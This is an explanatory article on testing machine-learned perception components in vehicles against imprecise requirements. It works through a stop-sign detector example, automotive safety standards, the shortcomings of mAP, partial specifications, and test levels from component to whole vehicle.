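# Testing learned vehicle components against imprecise requirements, from the single component to the whole vehicle

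## Why learned vehicle components are hard to verify, and at which levels they are tested

A learned component is a part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with known answers on many examples. Carmakers use these networks mainly for perception, which means identifying pedestrians, vehicles, lane markings or traffic signs in a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of points measured with laser pulses). Functions such as automatic emergency braking then act on what the network detects.

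Somebody has to check the component before the car goes on sale. For ordinary automotive software, engineers know how to do this. They write exact requirements, derive test cases from them and measure how much of the code the tests have executed. Two properties of learned components get in the way. The input is high-dimensional, meaning that it consists of so many numbers that tests can touch only a vanishing fraction of the possibilities. And the requirement is often fuzzy: people can apply it to most cases, but it gives no exact condition for judging every possible input. (The word has nothing to do with fuzzy logic here.)

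### A stop sign, from the camera to the brakes

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through one such task for BSI, the British standards body. A network must report the traffic signs, including stop signs, in images from the camera of a self-driving vehicle on British roads.

Pre-processing first evens out each image's light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the picture. This stage can also reject an image, for example because it is too dark or the camera has dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The network then draws a bounding box, defined by four coordinates, around each object it detects, and a classifier attaches a label such as "stop sign". The boxes and labels go into an object database together with data from other sensors. Tracking software uses the database to follow objects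 from frame to frame and estimate where they are. The database has limited room, so the software must merge some objects and discard others. A decision component uses the remaining objects to choose an action, and the control electronics apply the brakes.

The camera delivers many frames while the vehicle approaches a sign, so the decision component has several chances to register it. One missed frame may do no harm, but after a long run of missed frames the vehicle drives through the junction. Detecting a sign that is not there is also dangerous, because a car that brakes for an advertising board risks a rear-end collision. So is putting a real sign in the wrong place, for example when a sign for vehicles leaving the motorway makes the through traffic brake. Hawkins turns each of these dangers into a numerical requirement on the network.

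ISO/IEC (2025), in a technical specification on testing AI systems, defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of an intended use. For the stop-sign network, verification means checking whether it finds stop signs as reliably as its written requirement specifies, while validation means checking whether a vehicle with that network stops where it should. The network can pass verification while the vehicle fails validation, for instance because whoever wrote the requirement assumed a dry road and a short braking distance. Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" to mean data for comparing candidate models during development. This is unrelated to validation in the safety sense, and mixing up the two makes test reports confusing.

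In fog, the network may miss the sign because it performs poorly at low contrast, even though every chip and every line of code works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency in its standard ISO 21448, and calls the fog that exposes it a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency can lie in performance, as here, or in the specification, if nobody considered fog when writing the requirement. An insufficiency in one element does not necessarily lead to an accident by itself. It produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements.

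Whether the requirement should cover fog depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and traffic for which the developers designed the system. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), a guideline from a working group of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, takes the term from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD lists conditions but not how often they occur. The operational profile adds these frequencies. Testers need both because a weakness in thick fog matters more in a country where fog is common.

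Finally, a test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. For a single image, the oracle is usually a label drawn by hand. For a whole drive, it can be a measurement, such as whether the vehicle stopped before the line. Engineers often call the labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC warns that this name does not guarantee agreement with the real world.

### Millions of numbers per image

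Li and colleagues give an example specification for a colour camera with 720p resolution and 30 frames per second. At the usual 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, one image consists of 2,764,800 numbers, and the camera produces about 83 million numbers every second. (The specification also lists 300,000 pixels, which does not match 720p, but even that camera would produce 900,000 numbers per image.) If each number can take 256 values, the count of possible images has more than six million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can write down which ones to leave out.

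Ordinary software also has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so testers use a few standard techniques to choose inputs and find gaps in their tests. In an invented example, a function permits automatic braking only between 10 and 80 km/h. The tester divides the speeds into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the software should treat alike. Here the classes are below 10, from 10 to 80, and above 80. One or two values from each class represent the rest. Boundary-value analysis adds speeds at the edges, such as 9, 10, 80 and 81, because programmers easily write "less than" when they mean "at most". Code coverage measures which statements and branches the tests have executed, and a branch that no test reached indicates a missing test.

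Equivalence classes work for the speed limiter because its requirement and its code refer to the same variable, the speed. An image has no such variable. Moving a stop sign one pixel to the left changes thousands of pixel values but not the meaning, while a sticker in the right place changes few values and may change the output. A person can sort images into groups such as "stop sign, rain, dusk", but the network has no branch for rain, so nothing guarantees that it handles two rainy images in the same way.

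Testing boundary values works no better, because a sign doesn't become something else when one pixel changes from 127 to 128. A trained network does have boundaries where its output changes from "stop sign" to "no stop sign". But these are surfaces in a space of nearly three million dimensions. They aren't documented anywhere, and mapping them completely would require the exhaustive search that boundary value testing is meant to avoid.

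Code coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a typical detection network runs much the same loops of arithmetic for every image, so a single test with any photograph executes nearly every line. That test shows almost nothing about whether the network works, because a good network and a useless one can share the same code and differ only in their weights. ISO/IEC therefore assigns tests of code structure to the modules beneath the model and adds two test levels for AI systems: data quality testing, for the data behind the model, and model testing, for the model as a whole. It is also unclear what counts as a unit when unit testing a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), has an annex on how to identify software units within a network.

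Testing by input classes and boundaries still works, in a weaker form, if the tester applies it to the scene rather than the pixels. Hawkins separates the semantic input space, the roads and weather in which the vehicle must operate, from the syntactic input space, the format and resolution of the images. In the semantic space, the tester can again define classes and boundaries, such as rain from none to heavy or a sign with half its face covered. But one member no longer represents its whole class. A speed of 50 km/h could represent every speed between 10 and 80, but a rainy image that the network handles correctly is only weak evidence that it will handle other rainy images. The tester therefore needs many images from each class and has to count failures, where one pass used to be enough.

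### Requirements that nobody can write down exactly

No one has a definition of "pedestrian", in terms of what a camera measures, that settles every case a vehicle might meet. A woman walking on the pavement is a pedestrian, a man pushing a bicycle probably is, and a child on a scooter perhaps is. The definition would also have to settle whether to count a person in a wheelchair, a road worker half inside a manhole, and a passenger with one foot out of a taxi. Li and colleagues recommend testing with misleading objects as well, such as banners that show pictures of people. Drivers cope with nearly all of these cases without such a definition.

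"Visible" is just as imprecise. A stop sign in the open is visible and one behind a hedge is not, but when a branch covers half the sign, the word on it may or may not be readable. A distant sign takes up only a few pixels, and a person who saw it in the previous frame will find a sign that someone looking only at the current frame would miss.

The guideline by Li and colleagues gives an example requirement that is only partly precise. A forward-facing camera shall detect and classify moving and stationary cars and trucks up to 100 metres away, on highways and local roads, in all weather. The requirement sets exact, measurable limits for illumination (at least 0.1 lux), motion blur (under 20 pixels) and blur from poor focus (under 10 pixels), and the detector runs ten times a second. But the requirement does not specify whether a pickup with a camper on its back is a car or a truck, or whether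 "all weather" includes a blizzard in which no human would drive.

In practice, the people who label the images settle such questions one image at a time. For partly hidden signs, Hawkins requires the bounding box to contain the entire sign, including the hidden part. Another team could just as reasonably box only the visible part. A network trained under one rule can score lower on a test that follows the other, even though networks trained under either rule are equally safe.

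The training data of a learned component become part of its specification. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, describes this in terms of assumptions. Engineers of conventional systems state their assumptions openly and then check the system against them. In a learned system, the assumptions are in the architecture and the training data, and the test data add further assumptions about where the system may operate. Engineers make many of these assumptions unintentionally. If the vehicles collecting the data never passed a hospital, the data may contain hardly any wheelchairs, which narrows the effective definition of "pedestrian".

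When training and test labels share a mistake, testing against those labels cannot reveal it. Suppose the labellers skip people when only their legs are visible beneath a parked van. The network learns to skip them too, and still scores very well because the test labels also omit them. Under ISO 21448, this is an insufficiency of specification, and adding images labelled under the same rule will not reveal it. Finding it requires a check that does not rely on those labels, such as an expert review of the labelling rule with accidents in mind, or a test that passes or fails based on the vehicle's behaviour.

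Carmakers often get perception components from suppliers, and Li and colleagues argue that a carmaker cannot judge one without details of its data, architecture and training, on top of the usual software documents. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning an existing network changes its weights and thereby respecifies its behaviour, so earlier proofs and validations no longer hold. Hawkins's developers, for example, save a lot of computing by starting from the weights of a network that had served in an autonomous truck. By that reasoning, the truck's test results do not carry over to the car's network, however similar the two tasks look.

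### Why the combination is worse

Learned vehicle components are hard to verify because their input spaces are enormous and their requirements are vague. Either problem alone would be manageable. A program that sorts a list of a million numbers also has an enormous input space, but "sorted" has an exact definition, so a computer can check any number of random lists without human help, and a mathematician can prove the program correct for all of them. If a requirement were vague but there were only two hundred possible inputs, a panel of experts could look at each one and argue about the doubtful cases.

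A stop-sign detector has both problems. Without an exact definition, there is no statement to prove for all inputs and no automatic oracle to judge billions of images. Somebody has to label the images, or generate them so that the correct answer is known in advance, and this limits the number of tests. Because the input space is so large, those few tests have to represent a huge number of untested images, but testers can no longer justify this by inferring from one class member to the next.

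Ullrich and colleagues conclude that formal proofs of safety are not to be expected at this stage for complex AI systems. They also doubt that a general closed-form proof is a coherent goal, because such systems are used where nobody can state the relationship between inputs and outputs explicitly. That seems right for a claim like "detects every visible stop sign". Narrower proofs are still possible, for example that a small, exactly defined disturbance of one given image leaves the output unchanged. But for the requirement as a whole, the evidence will be statistical, showing how often the component failed on a particular kind of data.

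The randomness in a learned component's behavior comes from its training and from the scenes the camera happens to record on the road. Li and colleagues call learned components inherently stochastic, but their guideline assumes that the component does not learn in the vehicle. Its weights therefore stay fixed after training, and the same image on the same computer will normally give the same output, so a tester learns hardly more from running one image a thousand times than from running it once.

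### From the single component to the whole vehicle

Testers work at several levels because a result at one level does not automatically carry over to the next. At the component level, they feed images to the network alone and compare its bounding boxes and labels with the oracle. At the AI-system level, they test the network together with its pre- and post-processing. At the vehicle level, they test whether the complete car behaves properly.

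A system can make fewer or more errors than the network inside it. Its tracking software may fill in a sign that the network missed in one frame, but a full object database can discard a sign that the network detected correctly. Some causes of error are also absent from lower-level tests. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and the vibration of a badly mounted sensor, and neither shows up in a test on stored images from another car.

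Li and colleagues add a separate verification step for the target code, which developers produce by translating the verified model into code for the vehicle's own computer. This step comes before validation of the integrated driving function. Monitoring continues after the sale.

Tests at these levels can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the inputs are fixed in advance, so the output cannot affect them. Examples are scoring a network on labelled images and scenario replay, where engineers run new software on data recorded during an earlier drive. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next input. A late detection leads to late braking, and so to a different image in the next frame, only in a closed-loop test.

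ISO lists model-, software- and hardware-in-the-loop testing among the ways to examine selected scenarios, and engineers commonly add a vehicle-in-the-loop stage. Companies draw the lines a little differently, but the usual meanings are these:

- In a model-in-the-loop test nothing is real yet: the function exists as a model in the development environment, and it controls a simulated vehicle in simulated surroundings.
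- In a software-in-the-loop test the software is the real program meant for the car, while the computer it runs on is an ordinary one and the sensors, vehicle and road are simulated.
- In a hardware-in-the-loop test the vehicle computer is real and has to keep up in real time, while its inputs come from a simulation or a recording.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test a complete real car moves on a test track or stands on a roller bench, while a simulation supplies some or all of the other traffic.

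A hardware-in-the-loop test with recorded inputs is open-loop, despite its name. Whenever a simulation replaces something real, the results may differ from real ones. This difference is called the reality gap.

### What the standards cover

The current edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as everything works. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers the hazards that remain when nothing is broken. ISO says explicitly that these hazards matter for functions that use machine learning.

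*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) describes a case that shows why a developer needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A driving assistant lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly judges that a road qualifies, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and controllability to assign hazards to integrity levels from A to D, or to "quality management" below them if they need no special safety measures. Because the driver stays responsible, the false activation was placed in that lowest category. The ISO 21448 analysis rated severity (severe injuries, survival probable) and controllability the same, but under that standard the event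 called for a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed, without measuring it, that this risk was too high. The case shows that one analysis can catch a hazard that the other lets through, but not how often this happens.

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends both standards for AI elements in vehicles. According to ISO's summary, it focuses on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods. ISO writes in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on products or processes, so the document offers principles from which each project builds its own safety argument. Shortly before it was published, Ullrich and colleagues criticized automotive standards for covering data less thoroughly than general AI standards. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses at least part of this criticism with a clause on datasets.

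SAE International published the newest of the four documents, SAE J3321, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles*, on 16 March 2026. It is an information report with no mandatory requirements. It is narrower than ISO/PAS 8800 because it covers only verification and validation, but wider because it goes beyond safety and includes development tools such as automated labelling and generative AI that writes test scenarios.

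None of these documents has a newer edition as of 7 October 2026, but revisions of all three ISO documents are under way. A draft third edition of the software part of ISO 26262 is open for comment by ISO's members. ISO began studying a working draft for ISO 21448 on 3 July. On 7 October, it registered a project for a full international standard, ISO 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, alongside a second part with general requirements that later parts can refine for specific methods such as machine learning. J3321 is still in its first version.

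For testing, the duties in ISO/PAS 8800 are the ones that matter most here. As Hawkins lists them, developers must:

- test the AI components that can stand alone, and also the integrated AI system;
- derive test cases with a suitable mix of established methods, which include analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing from experience;
- give every test case of a component a pass/fail criterion, and cover the component's safety requirements across the specified input space;
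- specify the steps by which components combine into larger ones until the AI system is complete, and verify that the result follows its design and meets its requirements;
- confirm, in the safety validation, that the AI system fulfils its safety requirements once it sits in the surrounding vehicle system.

Developers must also report any part of the input space where the AI system falls short, so that the engineers of the surrounding system can compensate, for example by keeping the vehicle out of thick fog.

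The pass/fail duty seems an awkward fit for a statistical requirement. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement tolerates a small share of missed frames, so the result on a single frame cannot show whether the requirement is met. The sensible reading is that a "test case" for such a requirement is a whole set of images with a threshold on the score. Another duty on Hawkins's list, to provide confidence that the system has no unintended functionality, presents a similar difficulty. No finite set of images can show that a network never behaves strangely, but the duty is only to provide confidence, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to argue how much is enough.

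## Turning a vague requirement into one that can be tested

To test a rule such as "stop at stop signs", a tester needs a number to reach and a way of counting. Hawkins gets both by starting from the vehicle and working down to the network. A safety analysis sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs along those miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no values for the allowed misses or the number of signs. For illustration, if a vehicle meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one in 100,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 5,000.

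The network, however, works on single frames. The system architect therefore has to decide in how many frames the network must detect a sign before the vehicle can respond safely. This depends on the camera's frame rate and on how the decision component treats repeated detections. The vehicle must also register the sign early enough to stop without braking hard, and that distance follows from its top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. Hawkins ends up with three safety requirements (SR):

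- SR1: the network must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which such a sign is no more than 80 metres away.
- SR2: where the planned path has no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the AI system must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 80-metre distance in SR1 depends on a maximum speed that the requirement doesn't state. Suppose the vehicle needs one second to register the sign and then brakes comfortably, at 2.5 metres per second squared. It can then stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 64 km/h. From 60 mph (97 km/h), the limit on many British country roads, it would have to brake at nearly 7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. Anyone who reuses SR1 for a faster vehicle has to recalculate the distance.

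SR2 has two possible readings, because detectors usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each box. It could mean that at least 99% of the frames without a sign must be free of false detections, or that the network must not report a non-existent sign with a confidence above 99%. A network that reports a phantom sign in every frame with 98% confidence fails badly under the first reading but passes under the second. Hawkins surely means the share of frames, since the danger is a car that stops for no reason. Even then, a camera with 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour, so a 1% error rate allows 360 frames with a phantom sign. The tracking software can probably discard phantoms that last one frame each, but if each lasts thirty frames, the car may brake twelve times an hour.

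SR3 specifies neither a share of frames nor a range of distances. If it is read literally, a single sign placed 1.3 metres off, at any distance, breaches it. "Correct location" in SR1 presumably means within the same 1.2 metres, but SR1 allows errors in 5% of frames and SR3 allows none. The tester has to agree on a reading with the safety engineers before the test, because knowing which reading the network passes could bias the choice.

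### How many missed signs fit into 95% of frames

The original concern was missed signs, but SR1 limits missed frames, and the two can differ widely. In an example with invented values, a car approaching a sign at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and its camera records about 57 frames at 10 frames a second. Under SR1, the network may miss 5% of them, or about three frames per approach.

Suppose the misses are independent, so that the network has a 5% chance of missing the sign in each frame, regardless of the other frames. The chance of missing the sign in all 57 frames is 0.05 to the power of 57, or about 10<sup>-74</sup>. With comfortable braking, the car has to begin slowing about 39 metres before the sign, which leaves only 29 frames for detection. Even if the decision component needs 20 detections from those 29 frames, the network will fail to provide them for fewer than one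 sign in a million.

Now suppose that the network detects 19 of the signs in every frame where they appear, but misses the twentieth, which is half hidden by a hedge, in all 57 of its frames. The network has missed 57 of 1,140 frames, or exactly 5%, so it satisfies SR1 even though the car has driven through one stop sign in twenty. At 50 signs per 1,000 miles, that is 2.5 missed signs per 1,000 miles, 250 times the number allowed in the illustration above.

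Real errors lie between these extremes, but many causes of error last for a whole approach, such as a hedge blocking the sign, faded paint or low sun shining into the lens. Sensor noise is closer to the independent case. Another pattern is harmless, with the network always missing the sign in the three most distant frames, where it is smallest, and detecting it in all the others.

Pooling the frames from many drives can make the problem worse. A car that waits for a minute in a queue, with a stop sign in plain view 20 metres ahead, adds 600 easy frames to the count. With those frames included, the network can miss the sign in every frame of one approach in ten and still satisfy SR1.

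The remedy is to keep a per-sign requirement alongside the per-frame one. In the example, it could require the network to detect all but one in 5,000 signs at least 20 times before the braking point. Hawkins's derivation includes such a per-sign probability before it moves to frames. The vehicle's safety depends on performance per sign, but developers will still want the frame-based figure because every drive supplies thousands of frames.

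### One score in place of three requirements

Developers can't train or compare networks directly on SR1 to SR3, so Hawkins translates them into machine learning requirements (MLRs). MLR1 requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign.

To calculate this score, the tester first compares each predicted box with the labelled one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real signs that the network found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct. Accepting detections with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, and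 in some versions also over several IoU thresholds. MLR1 doesn't specify an IoU threshold, so two laboratories can test the same network on the same images and get different scores.

A network can reach an average precision of 0.90 while breaching any of the three safety requirements. The simplest case is SR1, which requires the network to find 95% of the signs. A network that finds only 92%, with good boxes and no false detections, breaches SR1 but has an average precision of 0.92.

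For SR2, suppose the network reports every real sign with a confidence above 0.9 and also reports phantom signs in every third frame with a confidence of 0.6. Average precision depends on how the detections rank by confidence. All the real signs rank above the phantoms, so the score is a perfect 1.0. But if the vehicle acts on every detection above 0.5, it acts on phantom signs in a third of all frames.

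SR3 fails because box overlap isn't a distance in metres. If a system estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box, a box 10% too small in width and height makes it place a sign 80 metres away at 89 metres. That is an error of 9 metres where SR3 allows 1.2, yet the IoU is 0.81, well above the usual threshold. At 10 metres, the same IoU gives an error of only 1.1 metres. A sideways shift can lower the IoU further while causing a much smaller error. If the box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the IoU falls to 0.67, but for a sign 75 centimetres wide the error is only 15 centimetres.

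Hawkins warns that anyone who defines a composite score has to understand how the separate measures combine in it, and he requires a justification that the mAP threshold satisfies SR1 to SR3. For SR3, he proposes to calculate distances from the video images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. As worded, this would show only that MLR1 is not needlessly strict. To rely on MLR1, a developer has to show the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the network fail MLR1, and the 80-metre example suggests that this will be hard. Measuring recall, false detections per frame and position error separately, at the confidence threshold that the vehicle will use, is less elegant but avoids this difficulty. The mAP can still be used to compare candidate networks during development.

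MLR2 extends the requirement to difficult conditions. The network must reach the same mAP over these ranges:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The table has 1,728 combinations, though some of them can't occur. MLR2 doesn't specify whether the network must reach 0.90 over all the images together, for each value (such as high fog), or for each combination of values. If 5% of the test images show high fog, a network that misses every sign in those images and finds all the others can still score 0.95 overall. The weather categories also need physical limits, such as defining "high" fog as visibility below 100 metres.

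### Specifying part of a concept

MLR1 and MLR2 make the counting precise, but the meaning of "stop sign" still depends on the labels. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, propose writing down as much of that meaning as possible. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one permits several outputs for some inputs, but it still applies to every input, including those missing from the collected data.

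Salay and Czarnecki give a sufficient condition for a pedestrian detector. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is a pedestrian. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition but may still be a pedestrian. A necessary condition rules objects out. If pedestrians are always less than 8 feet tall, then anything taller is not a pedestrian, but many shorter things aren't pedestrians either. Salay and Czarnecki add "with high likelihood" to both conditions, so both allow exceptions.

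An invariant specifies which changes to the input must not affect the output. If *F* is the classifier and *g* is the change, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. For example, shifting the content of an image one pixel to the right must not change how a pedestrian is classified. Other constraints come from context. A figure inside a shop window, for instance, can't be classified as a pedestrian because it may be a mannequin. A stop sign suits this approach better than a pedestrian does because traffic regulations fix its shape, colour and wording. But a photograph of a stop sign on an advertising board has the same features, so context is still needed to tell the two apart.

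A tester can check an invariant without labels by changing an image and seeing whether the output changes. Developers can also use partial specifications to find gaps in the training data, to guide training and to check outputs while the vehicle drives. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) used a partial specification to extend a dataset. They collected the attributes that most commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and added matching images.

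A specification could make considerably more testing methods applicable. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the methods in the edition of ISO 26262 then in force, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of the testing methods applied without a specification and 97% applied with one, even for a network whose inner workings nobody could interpret. Only 26% of the methods for reviews and analyses of the implementation applied, because such methods require people to understand what they are reading. The 97% figure assumes a full specification, so a partial one should make between half and 97% of the testing methods applicable.

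The main weakness is the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, arms and torsos, which nobody can define in terms of pixels either. A wire-frame model of the human body helps, since software can fit it to an image, but developers still have to train parts of that model on examples.

Sometimes a stricter requirement avoids the problem. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" does, and that programmers can implement it with lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. A vehicle that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. The stricter requirement isn't enough when the vehicle can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person. It doesn't help with stop signs, because the vehicle has to read them.

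### Human vision as the reference

No system can always meet the requirement "the classification must not change in snow", because enough snow hides the sign completely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) limits the requirement to changes that leave the sign recognisable to people. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's output either.

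Hu and colleagues turn this into two kinds of requirement. Under correctness-preservation, the network must score at least as high on changed images as on the originals, as long as the change stays within the range people tolerate. Under prediction-preservation, the network must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, to the same extent. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions, on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1. They calibrated the scale with about 2,000 participants across eight kinds of change.

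This approach justifies the threshold in a way that people outside the project can understand. It also fits Hawkins's interpretation of MLR2 in fog, which is that the network should spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Without a measured limit, that interpretation is as vague as MLR2 itself.

Both requirements are relative, so they have to accompany an absolute threshold. A network that recognises 60% of the signs in both clear and frosted images preserves its correctness, and one that gives every sign the same wrong label preserves its predictions. A limit based on the participants' judgements may also be too lenient for a car that is supposed to match a driver. The participants judged single pictures of cars, whereas a driver sees a sign get larger over several seconds and knows that junctions tend to have signs.

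### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

SR1 applies only to signs on the planned path and within 80 metres. MLR1 contains neither restriction, so a missed sign on a side road counts as much as a missed sign 30 metres ahead. The same problem arises in detecting other objects. According to *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), a detector that always reports a phantom object directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 metres behind.

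Two recent examples show that a perception system can score well and still make a dangerous error. In a scene from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit, so the proposed safety score is zero. A careful tester might have noticed a problem from the low recall alone, which makes the scene in *EPSM* (2025) more convincing. A car approaches a junction, and its perception misses one vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

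Researchers have tried several ways of building relevance into the score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models* compares what a planner does when given the detected objects with what it does when given the true ones. Two other papers use geometry. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives weight to objects that may collide with the car within 10 seconds, and *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for objects with different collision risks.

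Collision risk doesn't work as a score for stop signs, because the car won't hit the sign. A stop sign matters because of the traffic rule it marks, so a suitable score has to involve the planner or the traffic rules. It also matters whether the distance is overestimated or underestimated. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and counts overestimated distances among the typically critical ones. In the earlier calculation, a box 10% too small placed the sign 9 metres too far away, which would make the car brake late. A box 10% too large would place it 7 metres too near, which would only make the car brake early. The two boxes have almost the same IoU (0.81 and 0.83).

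A planner-based score changes when the planner changes, even if the detector stays the same. It also isn't clear that such scores predict driving performance better than simple counts do. The *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) warns against relying on planner-based scores alone, citing evidence that scores based on true and false detections still predicted driving performance best. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simple geometric constraints on the boxes, which need no planner, and checks the resulting score against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Because a sensible-looking weighting can still be wrong, any project that sets a threshold on a relevance-weighted score should run a similar check.

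### Linking the words of the ODD to data

The conditions in the requirement are a further difficulty, because an ODD describes them in words such as "fog" and "pedestrian", while the network processes pixel values and fails with a certain frequency. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) calls this difference the semantic gap and proposes to bridge it with three connected models.

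The fitness-for-purpose model combines a probabilistic model of the operational design domain (ODD), built from driving scenarios, with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the AI component. FMEA is an established engineering method that lists how each part can fail and what happens next. *Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes the fitness-for-purpose model as a model of the quality of the information that passes between the components.

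For the stop sign, the ODD model could estimate how often the vehicle approaches a stop sign with less than 100 metres of visibility. The FMEA would link fog to long runs of missed frames, and those runs to a late stop or no stop. The combined model would then estimate how often the decision component receives too few detections to stop the vehicle in time. This would again give a number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the measure Hawkins began with.

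The best argument for this method is that it alone accounts for how often a condition occurs. It is also the least developed method. Paardekooper and Borth call their work an outline, and each of the three models needs its own data and validation. Until a team has these, it can at least give every ODD term a measurable limit and record the operational profile.

### What engineers do in practice

Practitioners rarely achieve a clean chain of requirements. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al.) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Operational design domains (ODDs) and how to break requirements down came up in all seven interviews, and scenarios came up in six.

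Some participants start with a top-level goal. One gave the example of colliding with an object no more than once in a billion hours, which the team then divides among the parts of the architecture. Another rejected the classical approach, saying that nobody could capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle in requirements. That participant's team starts with a rough set of obvious requirements and learns from real-world tests how the vehicle should behave.

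Deriving each requirement from the one above it tends to fail close to the data. One engineer could work out from a vehicle function roughly how accurate the perception had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on software that other developers write. Another engineer asked whether finding 99% of the boxes is good enough, or whether 100% recall would make up for 50% precision. Clients sometimes sent well-written requirements with data that made them impossible to meet.

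One participant's team uses redundancy to make the numbers attainable. It runs several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian, and each one can have a moderate requirement. Like the frame calculation, this assumes that errors are independent. Two cameras that each miss 5% of the signs together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if both fail on the same foggy mornings.

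The sample came mainly from the Swedish car industry and the researchers' own contacts, and the interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Habibullah and colleagues extended the analysis in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, which reports that teams judge quality by tracking key indicators while running catalogues of scenarios.

Gauerhof (2023), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, also recommends refining the specification iteratively during development and keeping explicit links between requirements, data and models so that others can follow each change. Hawkins expects iteration too. A team may respond to test results by restricting the ODD, provided the vehicle enforces the restriction. But it should not keep lowering the threshold until the network passes, so it should fix each requirement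 before the test meant to verify it and test any revised requirement on new data.

### When the network has no list of objects

SR1 to SR3 assume a component that outputs a list of signs. An end-to-end driving network learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking commands. If it outputs no bounding boxes, a tester can't calculate its recall, precision or IoU. Some end-to-end networks contain perception modules trained jointly with the planning module, and a tester can score the output of the perception modules. But the planning module may also use information that isn't in the list of objects, so a correct list doesn't prove that the car will stop.

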